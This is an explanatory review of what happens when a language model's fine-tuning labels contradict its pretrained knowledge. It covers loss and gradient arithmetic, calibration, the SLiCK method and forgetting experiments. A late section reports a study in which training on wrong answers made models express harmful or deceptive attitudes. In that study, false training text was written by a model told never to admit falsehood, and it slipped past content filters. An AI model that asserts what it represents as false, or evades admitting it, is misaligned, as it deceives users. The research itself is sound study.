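# Conflicts between a language model's pretrained knowledge and its fine-tuning labels: detection, correction and recalibration

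## What counts as a conflict between a model's knowledge and a training label

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. The model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, but the fine-tuning examples also contain facts, and some of these contradict what it learned in pretraining.

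*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a conflict in OLMo2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. When asked "Who is the current US President?", the pretrained model tends to answer "Donald Trump", but the fine-tuning data, which reflect the year 2023, give "Joe Biden". Fine-tuning therefore has to replace an answer the model already has.

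A model can give an outdated answer even when its pretraining data included the newer fact. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers changed repeatedly between 2000 and 2023, and tested LLaMA2 on them. The model's pretraining text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Fine-tuning on the answers for 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62% in relative terms, and the improvement extended to questions outside the training set. Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen training questions that the model already answered correctly some of the time. At least some apparent ignorance of recent facts therefore arises because the model has learned several answers and produces an older one.

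### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. At each position the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit $z$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that only three tokens can begin the answer about the president, and that their logits are 5 for "Donald", 2 for "Joe" and 0 for "Barack". Softmax gives them probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

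In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies a prompt $x$ together with the answer $y$ that the model should give. That answer is the label. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the label more probable, by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

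Each term is the negative log probability of one label token, given the prompt and the label tokens before it. In the example, the term for "Joe" is −ln 0.047, or about 3.05. If the label had been "Donald Trump", the term for its first token would have been about 0.05. "Biden" is nearly certain to follow "Joe" and adds almost nothing, so almost all of the disagreement comes from the first token. The formula depends only on the probability of the label, not on how the model distributes the remaining probability among other answers or whether the label is true.

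### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to an answer or a token, but papers differ on which answer or token they mean. Diao and colleagues mean the label's token, which has a probability of 4.7% in the example, while Xue and colleagues mean the answer the model prefers, which has a probability of 94.7%. An example that is "low-confidence" in Diao and colleagues' usage can therefore be a "high-confidence error" in Xue and colleagues' usage.

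Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v) \log P(v)$$

The entropy for the three tokens above is 0.23, against a maximum of 1.10 if all three were equally likely. A model with no information about who the president is might instead give twenty first names 5% each. If the label starts with one of those names, the loss on it is 3.00, almost the same as for "Joe". The entropy is also 3.00, about thirteen times as high as in the first case. Two examples can therefore have nearly the same loss even though the model strongly favors a different answer in one and has no clear favorite in the other.

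Confidence calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, state the standard definition as follows. Let $c$ be the probability of the model's preferred answer, and let $y$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y - c \mid c\,] = 0$$

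that is, if the gap averages out to zero at every level of confidence. Of 100 questions that it answers at 80%, a calibrated model gets 80 right. One that gets 60 right is overconfident by 20 points. The property belongs to a set of answers and says little about any one of them: a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers at 95% is still wrong on about fifty, and its confidence gives no clue as to which fifty.

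From here on, "base model" means the model as it stands before the fine-tuning in question, whatever training it has already had. Nakkiran and colleagues use the term only for models fresh from pretraining, but the wider definition is more useful in work on fine-tuning conflicts. Diao and colleagues, for instance, start mostly from Qwen models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. A base model in this wider sense may not be well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining are well calibrated on question answering, but that later instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically breaks this calibration.

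### The four cases

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, without a supporting document in the prompt. For each training example, it matters whether the model has a settled answer and whether its leading answer agrees with the label. An answer is settled if the model gives it most of the probability and continues to do so when the question is repeated or rephrased.

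| | Leading answer agrees with the label | Leading answer contradicts the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Settled answer** | Known fact: the label's answer has, say, 95% | Knowledge conflict: a rival answer has 95%, the label's 5% |
| **No settled answer** | Knowledge gap with a lucky guess: the label's answer leads with 30% | Knowledge gap: another answer leads with 30%, the label's has 5% |

A label conflicts with a model's knowledge only if the model has a settled answer that contradicts the label. If the model has no settled answer, it has a knowledge gap, even when its best guess happens to be right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random still picks the label a quarter of the time. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of either knowledge or a conflict. There is no natural boundary between settled and unsettled answers, so the choice of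 threshold affects which examples count as conflicts and which count as gaps.

Xue and colleagues sort failures in a similar way. They look at examples that a model still gets wrong after SFT has converged and ask whether the base model lacked the knowledge or held a contrary belief. Unlike the definition in the table, their description of a conflict as a strong but incorrect belief assumes that the label is right.

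One study gives a rough idea of how common these conflicts are. Researchers used a GPT model to compare 35,000 fine-tuning entries with related passages retrieved from OLMo2's pretraining corpus. The GPT model classified 14.5% of the entries as contradicting the passages and 19.3% as having no counterpart in them. For professional knowledge, the shares were 18.4% and 27.4%. These figures measure conflicts with the corpus. A corpus can contain a false statement that the model doesn't confidently repeat, so the share of entries that contradict the model's confident answers could be quite different.

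Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, use "knowledge conflict" more broadly, for any discrepancy between a model's internal knowledge and the training data. They ask the model each medical exam question 100 times, sampling ten answers for each of ten orderings of the options, and score the share of answers that match the label. A question scores zero if the model chooses the same wrong option every time, which is a conflict in the narrower sense, but also if its answers are scattered over all the wrong options, which is a gap in its knowledge.

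*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion method that does measure both dimensions: how many of ten sampled answers agree with the label, and how consistent the ten are with one another. But it treats inconsistency as further evidence of conflict, whereas the table would treat it as a gap. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where in the nephron, the filtering unit of the kidney, about 20% of potassium reabsorption occurs, and the label is the thick ascending limb. The paper prints five sampled answers, of which three name the proximal convoluted tubule and two name the distal one. All five contradict the label, but they also disagree with one another. The model seems to exclude the right answer without consistently giving any one wrong answer. A two-by-two table handles this kind of mixed case badly.

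### What resembles a conflict

Differences in wording are the most common source of confusion, because the loss is computed on tokens rather than facts. A model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the label uses one form and the model prefers another, the model gives the label's first token a low probability even though the two agree on the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues deal with this by sampling many answers, using a second model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and adding up the share of samples with each form. If six of ten samples give Paris in one phrasing, three give it in another and one gives Rome, the confidence in Paris is 90%.

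Diao and colleagues define "confident conflicts" as tokens where both the model's entropy and the probability it assigns to the label are low. In their opening example, the model would predict "ball" for a picture, but the label is "truncated icosahedron". Both names can be true of the same football. They found that the tokens meeting their criterion were largely specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise. Expecting a different first name in a word problem does not involve a false belief about the world. Token-level conflicts may do harm whatever their cause, but they include much more than contradictions of the model's knowledge.

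A training label conflicts with a model's knowledge when it contradicts an answer the model has settled on, whether or not the label is true. A false label (a mislabelled example) therefore creates a conflict when the model is sure of the right answer, but not when the model has no settled answer. Bad labels are common enough to matter. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their automatically generated questions by hand and judged 15 faulty.

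Two labels in the dataset can also contradict each other, regardless of what the model learned beforehand. Training on both can leave the model without the settled answer it might otherwise have had. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model, gave two competing answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 after fine-tuning on contradictory facts. A model trained on consistent data gave its one answer 0.66. Both competing answers ranked in the top two in almost nine runs out of ten, which suggests that the averages don't come from a model that strongly favors one answer on half the questions and the other on the rest.

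*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studies conflicts between a model's knowledge and a document in its prompt. This is a separate problem because it arises while the model is answering and changes no weights. Much of the literature on "knowledge conflict" is about that problem. A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, as *MillStone* (2025) summarises it, distinguishes conflicts between prompt and memory, between parts of the prompt, and within memory, a list that does not include conflicts between a model's knowledge and its training labels.

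### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" is also ambiguous. In one usage it means correcting a model's facts. In *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022) added a small set of new parameters to the language model T5 and trained them on true statements. On a test of 100 facts, the share the model got wrong, by their measure, fell from 48% to 17%. They call this knowledge calibration. Xue and colleagues use the term "knowledge conflict calibration" for training a model on documents that contradict its mistakes.

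The other usage is the statistical one defined above, which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes as how well predicted confidence matches the empirical probability of being correct. Chen and colleagues use "recalibrating" in this sense to describe discouraging a question-answering model from offering any single answer when its sources disagree.

A model's belief and its confidence can change independently. If training shifts a model from 95% on "Donald Trump" to 95% on "Joe Biden", its belief has changed but its confidence has not. If training lowers "Donald Trump" from 95% to 60%, the model is less sure of the same answer. A model that knows nothing can still be perfectly calibrated if it gives each of four options 25% and is right a quarter of the time. Clearer names are belief correction, for changing which answer the model holds, and confidence calibration, for matching its stated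 probabilities to its accuracy.

### Correct the belief or protect it

Research is divided on how to handle a genuine conflict, such as when a model assigns 95% probability to one answer and 5% to the label. Xue and colleagues treat such cases as the model's misconceptions and try to correct them. Diao and colleagues treat them mostly as sound knowledge that training on the label could damage. They attribute much of the loss of general ability in fine-tuning to forcing the model to fit these label tokens, so their method reduces the training signal on them.

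Diao and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts, which requires overriding the old belief, and that it will preserve a base model's confident errors along with its knowledge. But training a model on labels that contradict its knowledge can also hurt performance, even when the labels are true. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on correct facts that contradicted their knowledge performed significantly worse than models fine-tuned on answers consistent with it.

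Probability and entropy cannot show whether the model or the label is wrong, because they describe only the model. In the president question, the label "Joe Biden" was correct in 2023, and the model's belief, "Donald Trump", was out of date. A developer who reused the same dataset and model after January 2025 would get the same probability and entropy, but the label would now be wrong.

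## What training on a contradicted belief does to the model

When a developer fine-tunes a model on a label that contradicts its settled answer, the model may still give its old answer when training ends, or it may learn the label but lose other knowledge. A common explanation for this loss, which can be checked with a short calculation, is that a contradicting label produces a much larger update than other labels do.

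### How hard a contradicting label pushes

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. The gradient states how much the loss would change if each number in the model rose slightly, and each training step moves those numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation begins at the logits and works backward through the model's layers. For a single label token $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y) = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

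Differentiating with respect to the logit of any token $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the label and 0 for every other token, so the gradient is $P(y) - 1$ for the label's logit and the token's predicted probability for every other logit. A training step subtracts the gradient, so it raises the label's logit in proportion to $1 - P(y)$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability.

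A label can have a probability of 0.01 in a knowledge conflict, where a single other token has the remaining 0.99, or in a knowledge gap, where the label is one of a hundred equally likely tokens.

| | Conflict: one rival at 0.99 | Gap: a hundred tokens at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Gradient on the label's logit | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Gradient on the other logits | 0.99 on the rival | 0.01 on each of 99 tokens |
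| Size (norm) of the whole gradient | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Rival's lead over the label, in log-odds | 4.6 | 0 |

The norm, which is the square root of the summed squares, is $\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.99^2}$ for the conflict and $\sqrt{0.99^2 + 99 \times 0.01^2}$ for the gap. The conflict's gradient is about 40% larger. The difference can't get much bigger, because if the label has probability $p$, the norm always lies between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, however the model distributes the remaining probability.

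Diao and colleagues write that a confident conflict induces "a very large gradient" and that gradients are smaller when the model is uncertain. For labels with equal probability, though, the gradient with respect to the logits is at most about 40% larger in a confident conflict. Their description fits typical tokens better, because an uncertain model often gives the label a fair chance. If the label and one other token have 50% each, the gradient norm is 0.71, half that of a confident conflict. If the model already gives the label 99%, the norm is at most 0.014. These differences come mainly from the label's probability, not the model's entropy. Diao and colleagues' own map of gradient sizes fits this, as they note that low-probability tokens have the largest gradients.

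The gradient on the weights can behave differently from the gradient on the logits, which are only the last step of the model's computation. For the final layer of weights, the ratio stays at about 1.4 if the layer's inputs are of similar size in both cases. For earlier layers, it also depends on which tokens are in conflict, because the gradient passed back is roughly the difference between the model's internal vectors for the rival and the label. Two first names, for example, may have similar vectors, which makes this gradient small. A conflict can therefore produce a smaller weight gradient than a gap does.

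The conflict and the gap differ more in their log-odds. In the conflict, the rival answer leads the label by $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6, and training has to close that lead before the label becomes the model's top answer. Suppose training could move the logits directly, with a step size of 0.1. The label in the gap would take the lead after one step, while the label in the conflict would need about 28 steps to draw level. At that point its probability would be 50%, which the label in the gap would reach only after about 55 steps because it has 99 rivals. So in this simple model, the conflict is slower only in that the old answer remains the most probable for longer.

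Real training changes weights that many facts share, so these step counts don't carry over. But the calculation suggests another way conflicts could do damage. Training on a gap spreads the downward push over many tokens that the model had no particular reason to prefer, whereas training on a conflict directs the same total push at one learned answer, and the weights behind that answer may also support other knowledge. Diao and colleagues nearly eliminated the decline in general ability on their benchmarks by leaving the tokens lowest in both entropy and probability out of the loss. This is evidence that training on these tokens does harm, but it doesn't show that the size of their gradients is the reason.

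### Labels that the model does not learn

Xue and colleagues measured how often a fine-tuned model fails to learn examples it was trained on. They trained until the loss converged, then turned each training example into a multiple-choice question with the original answer as the correct option and several plausible but wrong alternatives. The fine-tuned model answered each question five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model was right in less than 20% of the runs, meaning it got all five wrong. Across ten datasets, 15.3% (±2.1 points) of the examples were unlearned.

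The test is fairly strict, but guessing can still affect it. With four options, as in the paper's example, a model that guessed at random would get all five attempts wrong on 24% of the questions. The model may therefore have no firm answer for some of the unlearned examples, although Xue and colleagues report that the set was stable across repeated runs.

They then sorted the failures by cause:

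| Cause | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge missing from the base model | 18.7% |
| Conflict between the base model and the label | 13.2% |
| Contradictions within the fine-tuning data | 14.1% |
| Forgetting of examples seen earlier in fine-tuning | 17.4% |
| Too little training | 14.6% |

Xue and colleagues don't say what these percentages are shares of. They can't be shares of all training examples, because they add up to 78% and only 15.3% of examples were unlearned. They are probably shares of the unlearned examples, or of the 1,000 most consistent failures selected for diagnosis. Either way, 22% have no listed cause. If the 13.2% is a share of all unlearned examples, conflicts with the base model account for about 2% of the training data.

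A bigger problem is the table's criterion for a conflict, which is a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.3 between the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical, and it measures how much training changed them, not whether the model disagreed with the label. If the base model gives a rival answer 95% and the label 5%, and fine-tuning only shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.005. The model has resisted the label, but the example would not count as a conflict. A shift to 20% and 80% gives 0.33, which would count, but by then the model usually chooses the label and has learned the example. The 13.2% is so only weak evidence of how often conflicts cause failures.

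Xue and colleagues also use a more natural definition, in which a conflict is a wrong answer that the base model gives with high confidence. By that measure, conflicts ranged from 9.3% of a dataset (Qwen-14B on commonsense questions) to 15.2% (LLaMA2-7B on medical exam questions). If about a tenth of labels conflict with the model and only about 2% remain unlearned for that reason, the model learns most conflicting labels through ordinary fine-tuning. This inference is rough because the two estimates use different definitions and datasets.

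Labels that contradict a model's existing knowledge seem to take longer to learn. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) taught small language models facts that were either new or contradicted what the models had already learned. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, needed twice as many passes through the data for the contradictory facts as for the new ones. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, the models learned fewer of the contradictory facts than of the new ones under the same settings.

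A model can also learn to state the label without fully losing its old belief. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. On new questions from the same subject, the model wrote answers about as wrong as those in its training data. But given a choice between a true and a false answer, it still assigned the true one more probability. This complicates Xue and colleagues' result, because a multiple-choice test can suggest that a model failed to learn an answer it would give to an open-ended question.

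*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports similar instability in LLaMA-3.1 models edited to hold a new fact. The models contradicted that fact in response to 4.1% to 29.3% of direct questions, depending on the editing method. Questions designed to challenge the new fact raised the rate sharply. The highest rate was 95.6%, for an unedited Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that was forced to state the new fact and then contradicted it.

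*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that training the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on false versions of facts only partly replaced its old answers. The model also began to answer correctly 7.1% of the questions whose true answers it could not give before, so training on false answers had somehow made some true ones easier to retrieve.

### When true labels do worse than false ones

The experiments in *Learning or Self-aligning?* compare the effect of agreeing and disagreeing labels on the model as a whole. The researchers used four base models: LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. They gave each one multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and recorded its answers. From these they built three training sets of equal size for each model and field:

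- Harmonious: questions that the model answered correctly, with the correct labels.
- Incompatible: questions that the model answered wrongly, with the correct labels.
- Self-aligning: the same questions as in the incompatible set, but with the model's own wrong answers as labels.

They mixed in general instruction data and tested each fine-tuned model on unseen questions from the same dataset, and on questions from the same field and from other fields in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Averaged over the sixteen combinations of model and field, the accuracies were:

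| Test questions | Harmonious | Self-aligning | Incompatible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset | 49.1% | 43.1% | 37.8% |
| Same field, MMLU | 56.0% | 51.2% | 41.4% |
| Other fields, MMLU | 52.1% | 48.8% | 41.9% |

Models trained entirely on wrong answers that matched their own beliefs (the self-aligning set) outscored models trained on correct answers that contradicted those beliefs, by 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points on the three tests. They scored higher in 45 of the 48 individual comparisons. The two sets contain the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Difficulty could explain part of the harmonious set's advantage, because that set consists of questions that were easy enough for the model to get right.

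Some of the gaps are large. Mistral-7B, trained on history questions, scored 67.7% on MMLU history after harmonious training, 50.1% after self-aligning training and 29.4% after incompatible training. Random guessing would score about 25%.

In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write out the knowledge needed for each incompatible question and added it to the training example, so that the model being trained could find the answer in the text instead of recalling it. Average accuracy for the three smaller models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. The same correct labels did much less harm when they didn't require the model to replace what it knew or learn something new.

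One study of 96 fine-tuned models concluded that fine-tuning works best when it preserves the model's existing knowledge. Models that stayed closer to the base model's ranking of the answer options tended to score higher, even after adjusting for the base model's score. The correlation was about 0.8 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.19 to 0.27 for LLaMA-2-7B, which was not statistically significant.

The experiment counts an example as "incompatible" whenever the model answered it wrongly, whether or not the model was confident. The incompatible set therefore includes facts the model simply didn't know, along with facts that contradict its beliefs. Training on unfamiliar facts may also do harm, so the experiment is less informative about genuine conflicts than it first appears.

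The poor results may also have another cause. Every label in the incompatible set differs from the model's first choice, so the model could learn to avoid its first choice in general. This would lower its score in every field, including those where its first choice is usually right. Real datasets rarely consist only of contradictions, and in the study a mixture of incompatible and self-aligning examples most often gave the best results, though the best proportion varied by model and field. A moderate number of contradicting labels may therefore do far less harm than the averages in the table suggest.

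### Contradictions and unrelated facts

Clemente and colleagues tested more directly whether learning a contradiction destroys unrelated knowledge. They first trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, on 2,000 short factual statements. They then taught it 1,000 new facts, mostly about invented people and places, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". In the contradictory condition, they added a third stage that contradicted 10, 100 or 1,000 of the new facts. In both conditions, they measured how many of the original 2,000 facts the model still got right.

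They repeated this while updating only the 8,000 neurons that earlier training had changed least, to try to keep the new information separate from the old.

| Update | Unrelated facts still right after full fine-tuning | The same, updating only little-used neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 new facts | about 93% | above 98% |
| 10 contradictory facts | 10.7% | 90.9% |
| 100 contradictory facts | 23.8% | 43.3% |
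| 1,000 contradictory facts | 18.2% | 21.8% |

Training on ten contradictory facts made the model forget most of the 2,000 unrelated facts. Restricting the update to little-used neurons seems to reduce this loss, but only because the model learned just 2% of the contradictory facts. With 1,000 contradictory facts, the restricted update taught the model 28% of them, and it still forgot most of the unrelated facts.

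Full fine-tuning taught the contradictory facts with at least 99% accuracy on the wording used in training, but only 43% to 58% on paraphrases. Clemente and colleagues also tried ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing individual facts. After 1,000 contradictions, MEMIT preserved 60.5% of the unrelated facts but taught only 19.8% of the new answers. ROME did poorly on both measures.

The larger models GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) also learned new facts with little loss of unrelated knowledge, but they lost much of that knowledge when trained on contradictory facts. GPT-2 XL lost it even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictory facts.

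The conditions that produced 93% and 18.2% differ in more than contradiction. The contradictory runs had an extra stage of training, and full fine-tuning needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA with equal settings showed the same contrast. The subject matter also differed: the new facts concerned invented names, while the contradictions changed the answers for names the model had already seen in training. Training the model to change many of those answers could also make it less likely to give the other answers it had learned in the same format.

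Under full fine-tuning, contradicting ten facts did more harm than contradicting 1,000. This is the hardest result to interpret, because ten contradictions should do less harm if contradiction itself causes the damage. Clemente and colleagues chose their training settings by how well the model learned 10,000 facts, and those settings may be too aggressive for ten. They tested new facts only in batches of 1,000, so their results don't show how much harm training on ten facts does without contradiction.

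The beliefs in this experiment were also unusual because the model had learned them, or at least had them reinforced, during a brief round of fine-tuning on single sentences shortly before. Knowledge that appears thousands of times in varied training documents may be more robust. The contradictions were counterfactual statements with no supporting context, whereas a real correction often comes with information that explains it.

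### Evidence from models of 2026

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on current models in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, using three Qwen models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Gemma-4-31B. For each update, they replaced a true fact with a plausible false one, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and trained the model with LoRA on 150 questions and answers that expressed the change. They added 500 ordinary questions to protect the model's other knowledge.

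They then tested other facts that the model had answered correctly before the update, all within five links of the changed fact in a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia. Two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. Over some 139,000 pairs of updated and tested facts, the model's answer to the tested fact became wrong about 36% of the time. Confusion between similar names explains little of this, because pairs with very similar names had an error rate of 64% but made up less than 1% of the total.

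All four models were more likely to start getting popular facts wrong than obscure ones. Zhang and colleagues define a fact's popularity as the number of other facts in the graph with the same answer, so a fact whose answer is a major country would rank high. Updates to popular facts also tended to spread more errors, most clearly in the 9-billion-parameter model.

Modern models are therefore still vulnerable to this kind of damage, and greater size doesn't seem to protect them, since the 2-billion-parameter model was the most resistant. But the study only partly replicates Clemente and colleagues' work. It concerns facts with some link to the change, however remote, and every update contradicted a true fact. Without a matching set of updates that only added new facts, it can't show how much of the 36% is due to contradiction and how much to fine-tuning in general.

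Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on wrong answers changed how their Qwen3.6-27B models behaved on unrelated questions. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of the models' answers to a standard set of open-ended questions were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful or deceptive attitudes. The figure was over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. Other researchers had already seen this effect, known as emergent misalignment, after training on overtly harmful data such as bad medical advice, but here the training data contained only errors. The models' general knowledge did not collapse as GPT-2's had. They kept nearly all of their accuracy on MMLU, with slight losses at some levels of the trivia data, although MMLU would not reveal the loss of a few thousand particular facts.

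Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the effect to a mismatch between what the model says and what it still represents as true. To test this, they chose twelve recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true account, and trained it on two versions of a false account of each. For one version, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never acknowledge that it was false. The other version described a world in which the false account was true, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions from the training data for both versions. They then used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the fine-tuned model still favored the truth.

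With the instructed version, the model became more misaligned the more the old belief survived (a correlation of 0.96 across the facts). The version with a coherent story replaced the old belief more thoroughly and caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts. Two filters for harmful content caught most of the overtly harmful data, but one flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset and the other at most 1.2%.

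If this explanation is right, the worst outcome for a developer is a model that has learned to give the label as its answer while keeping its old belief. That model would still pass an accuracy test on the fine-tuning task. The explanation is uncertain, though, because the story version also differed from the instructed one in its wording, and text written under instructions never to admit a falsehood may by itself teach a model to be evasive.

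The researchers argue that training on true updates carries the same risk, since a model can't distinguish a true statement it disbelieves from a false one. Their experiments don't test this, because every contradicting label they used was false. It is still unknown whether a model would become misaligned after learning a true update, such as a change in who holds an office.

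## Telling a contradiction from a gap in knowledge

Much of the research on fine-tuning and factual errors is about facts missing from a model's pretrained knowledge, rather than facts the model has wrong. Many of these studies identify missing facts with SLiCK, a method that classifies facts by how often the model gives the labelled answer, regardless of its other answers. The facts that SLiCK marks as "Unknown" can therefore be either gaps or conflicts, which limits what developers can learn about conflicts from these studies.

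### How SLiCK sorts facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to find out which training examples are new to a model. They put four solved examples before each question, a "few-shot" prompt, to show a model without fine-tuning what form the answer should take. For each of ten different sets of examples, they record the greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes the most likely answers even more likely.

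This gives 170 answers per question. SLiCK compares them with the label:

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All match | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some match | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None match | At least one matches | 17% |
| Unknown | None match | None match | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on EntityQuestions, a set of questions such as "Where was X born?" with answers from the database Wikidata. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that didn't match and found that 90 were wrong, while the other 10 were paraphrases of the label or differed from it in how specific they were.

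### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions covering 12 relations, such as birthplace or spouse, and varied the share of Unknown facts in each set. They trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time it had learned every example. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

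The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set barely changed the test results. Accuracy fell later, as the model learned them. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end of training, whereas it stayed above 98% when the training set contained only HighlyKnown facts.

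A simple regression describes the overall pattern well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned so far. Learning a training set made up entirely of Unknown facts lowers test accuracy by about 8 points, or by 3 points on seven relations that were absent from training.

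Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general tendency to give answers its knowledge doesn't support. Consistent with this, when they changed the labels of the Unknown facts to "I don't know", accuracy no longer fell with longer training. It stayed at 61.8% on the questions the model answered, which were 56% to 59% of the total.

### Why a score of zero is ambiguous

One of the paper's examples of an Unknown fact is the question "Where is Benedict located?", with the label "Hubbard County". The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so it seems to have had no settled answer. A model that answered "Louisiana" every time would have a knowledge conflict instead. But like KaFT, SLiCK counts only matches with the label, so both models would score zero and SLiCK would classify the fact as Unknown for both.

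SLiCK can also classify a conflict as knowledge. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to a rival answer and 5% to the label, whatever the prompt. At a temperature of 0.5, the label's probability falls to $0.05^2/(0.05^2+0.95^2)$, or about 0.28%. The chance that at least one of 160 samples matches the label is 36%, so SLiCK would classify about a third of such conflicts as WeaklyKnown and the rest as Unknown.

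Guessing can look like knowledge too. If the model guesses evenly among twenty answers and the label is one of them, about 5% of its samples will match the label, and at least one almost certainly will. This may partly explain why only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. There are far fewer countries than birthplaces to guess from, although the model may also have learned more of the country answers.

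Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts about real people, such as Barack Obama being born in London, because the model might know the true answer, which would make the example an update rather than a new fact. This excludes conflicts in which the model is right and the label is deliberately false, but not those in which a true label contradicts the model's confident mistake, which are the cases a developer would most like to correct.

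Separating these cases from gaps requires comparing the wrong answers with each other. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. Xue and colleagues instead set a threshold for the model's confidence in its wrong answer, and entropy can serve a similar purpose. Gekhman and colleagues report no such breakdown, so we don't know what share of their Unknown facts are conflicts.

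Some Unknown facts may also be stored in the model but hard to retrieve. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied SLiCK to two models and fine-tuned them only on MaybeKnown facts. Afterwards, 3.4% of the Unknown facts for Qwen2-7B and 8.3% for LLaMA3-8B had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although the models had not trained on them. Part of this movement is due to chance, since the prompts and samples are random.

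The drop of 8.3 points in the regression is therefore an average over conflicts and gaps, and in principle conflicts could account for all of it. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so learning a full set of conflicts could lower it by at most 36.9 points if the linear pattern held that far. Conflicts would then have to make up at least 22% of the Unknown facts for the gaps to be harmless. The experiment can't rule this out, but later work with invented names makes it unlikely.

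Gekhman and colleagues suggest that developers stop training early or remove Unknown facts from the data. Both would protect existing knowledge but leave many of the model's confident mistakes in place, because the labels that correct those mistakes also count as Unknown.

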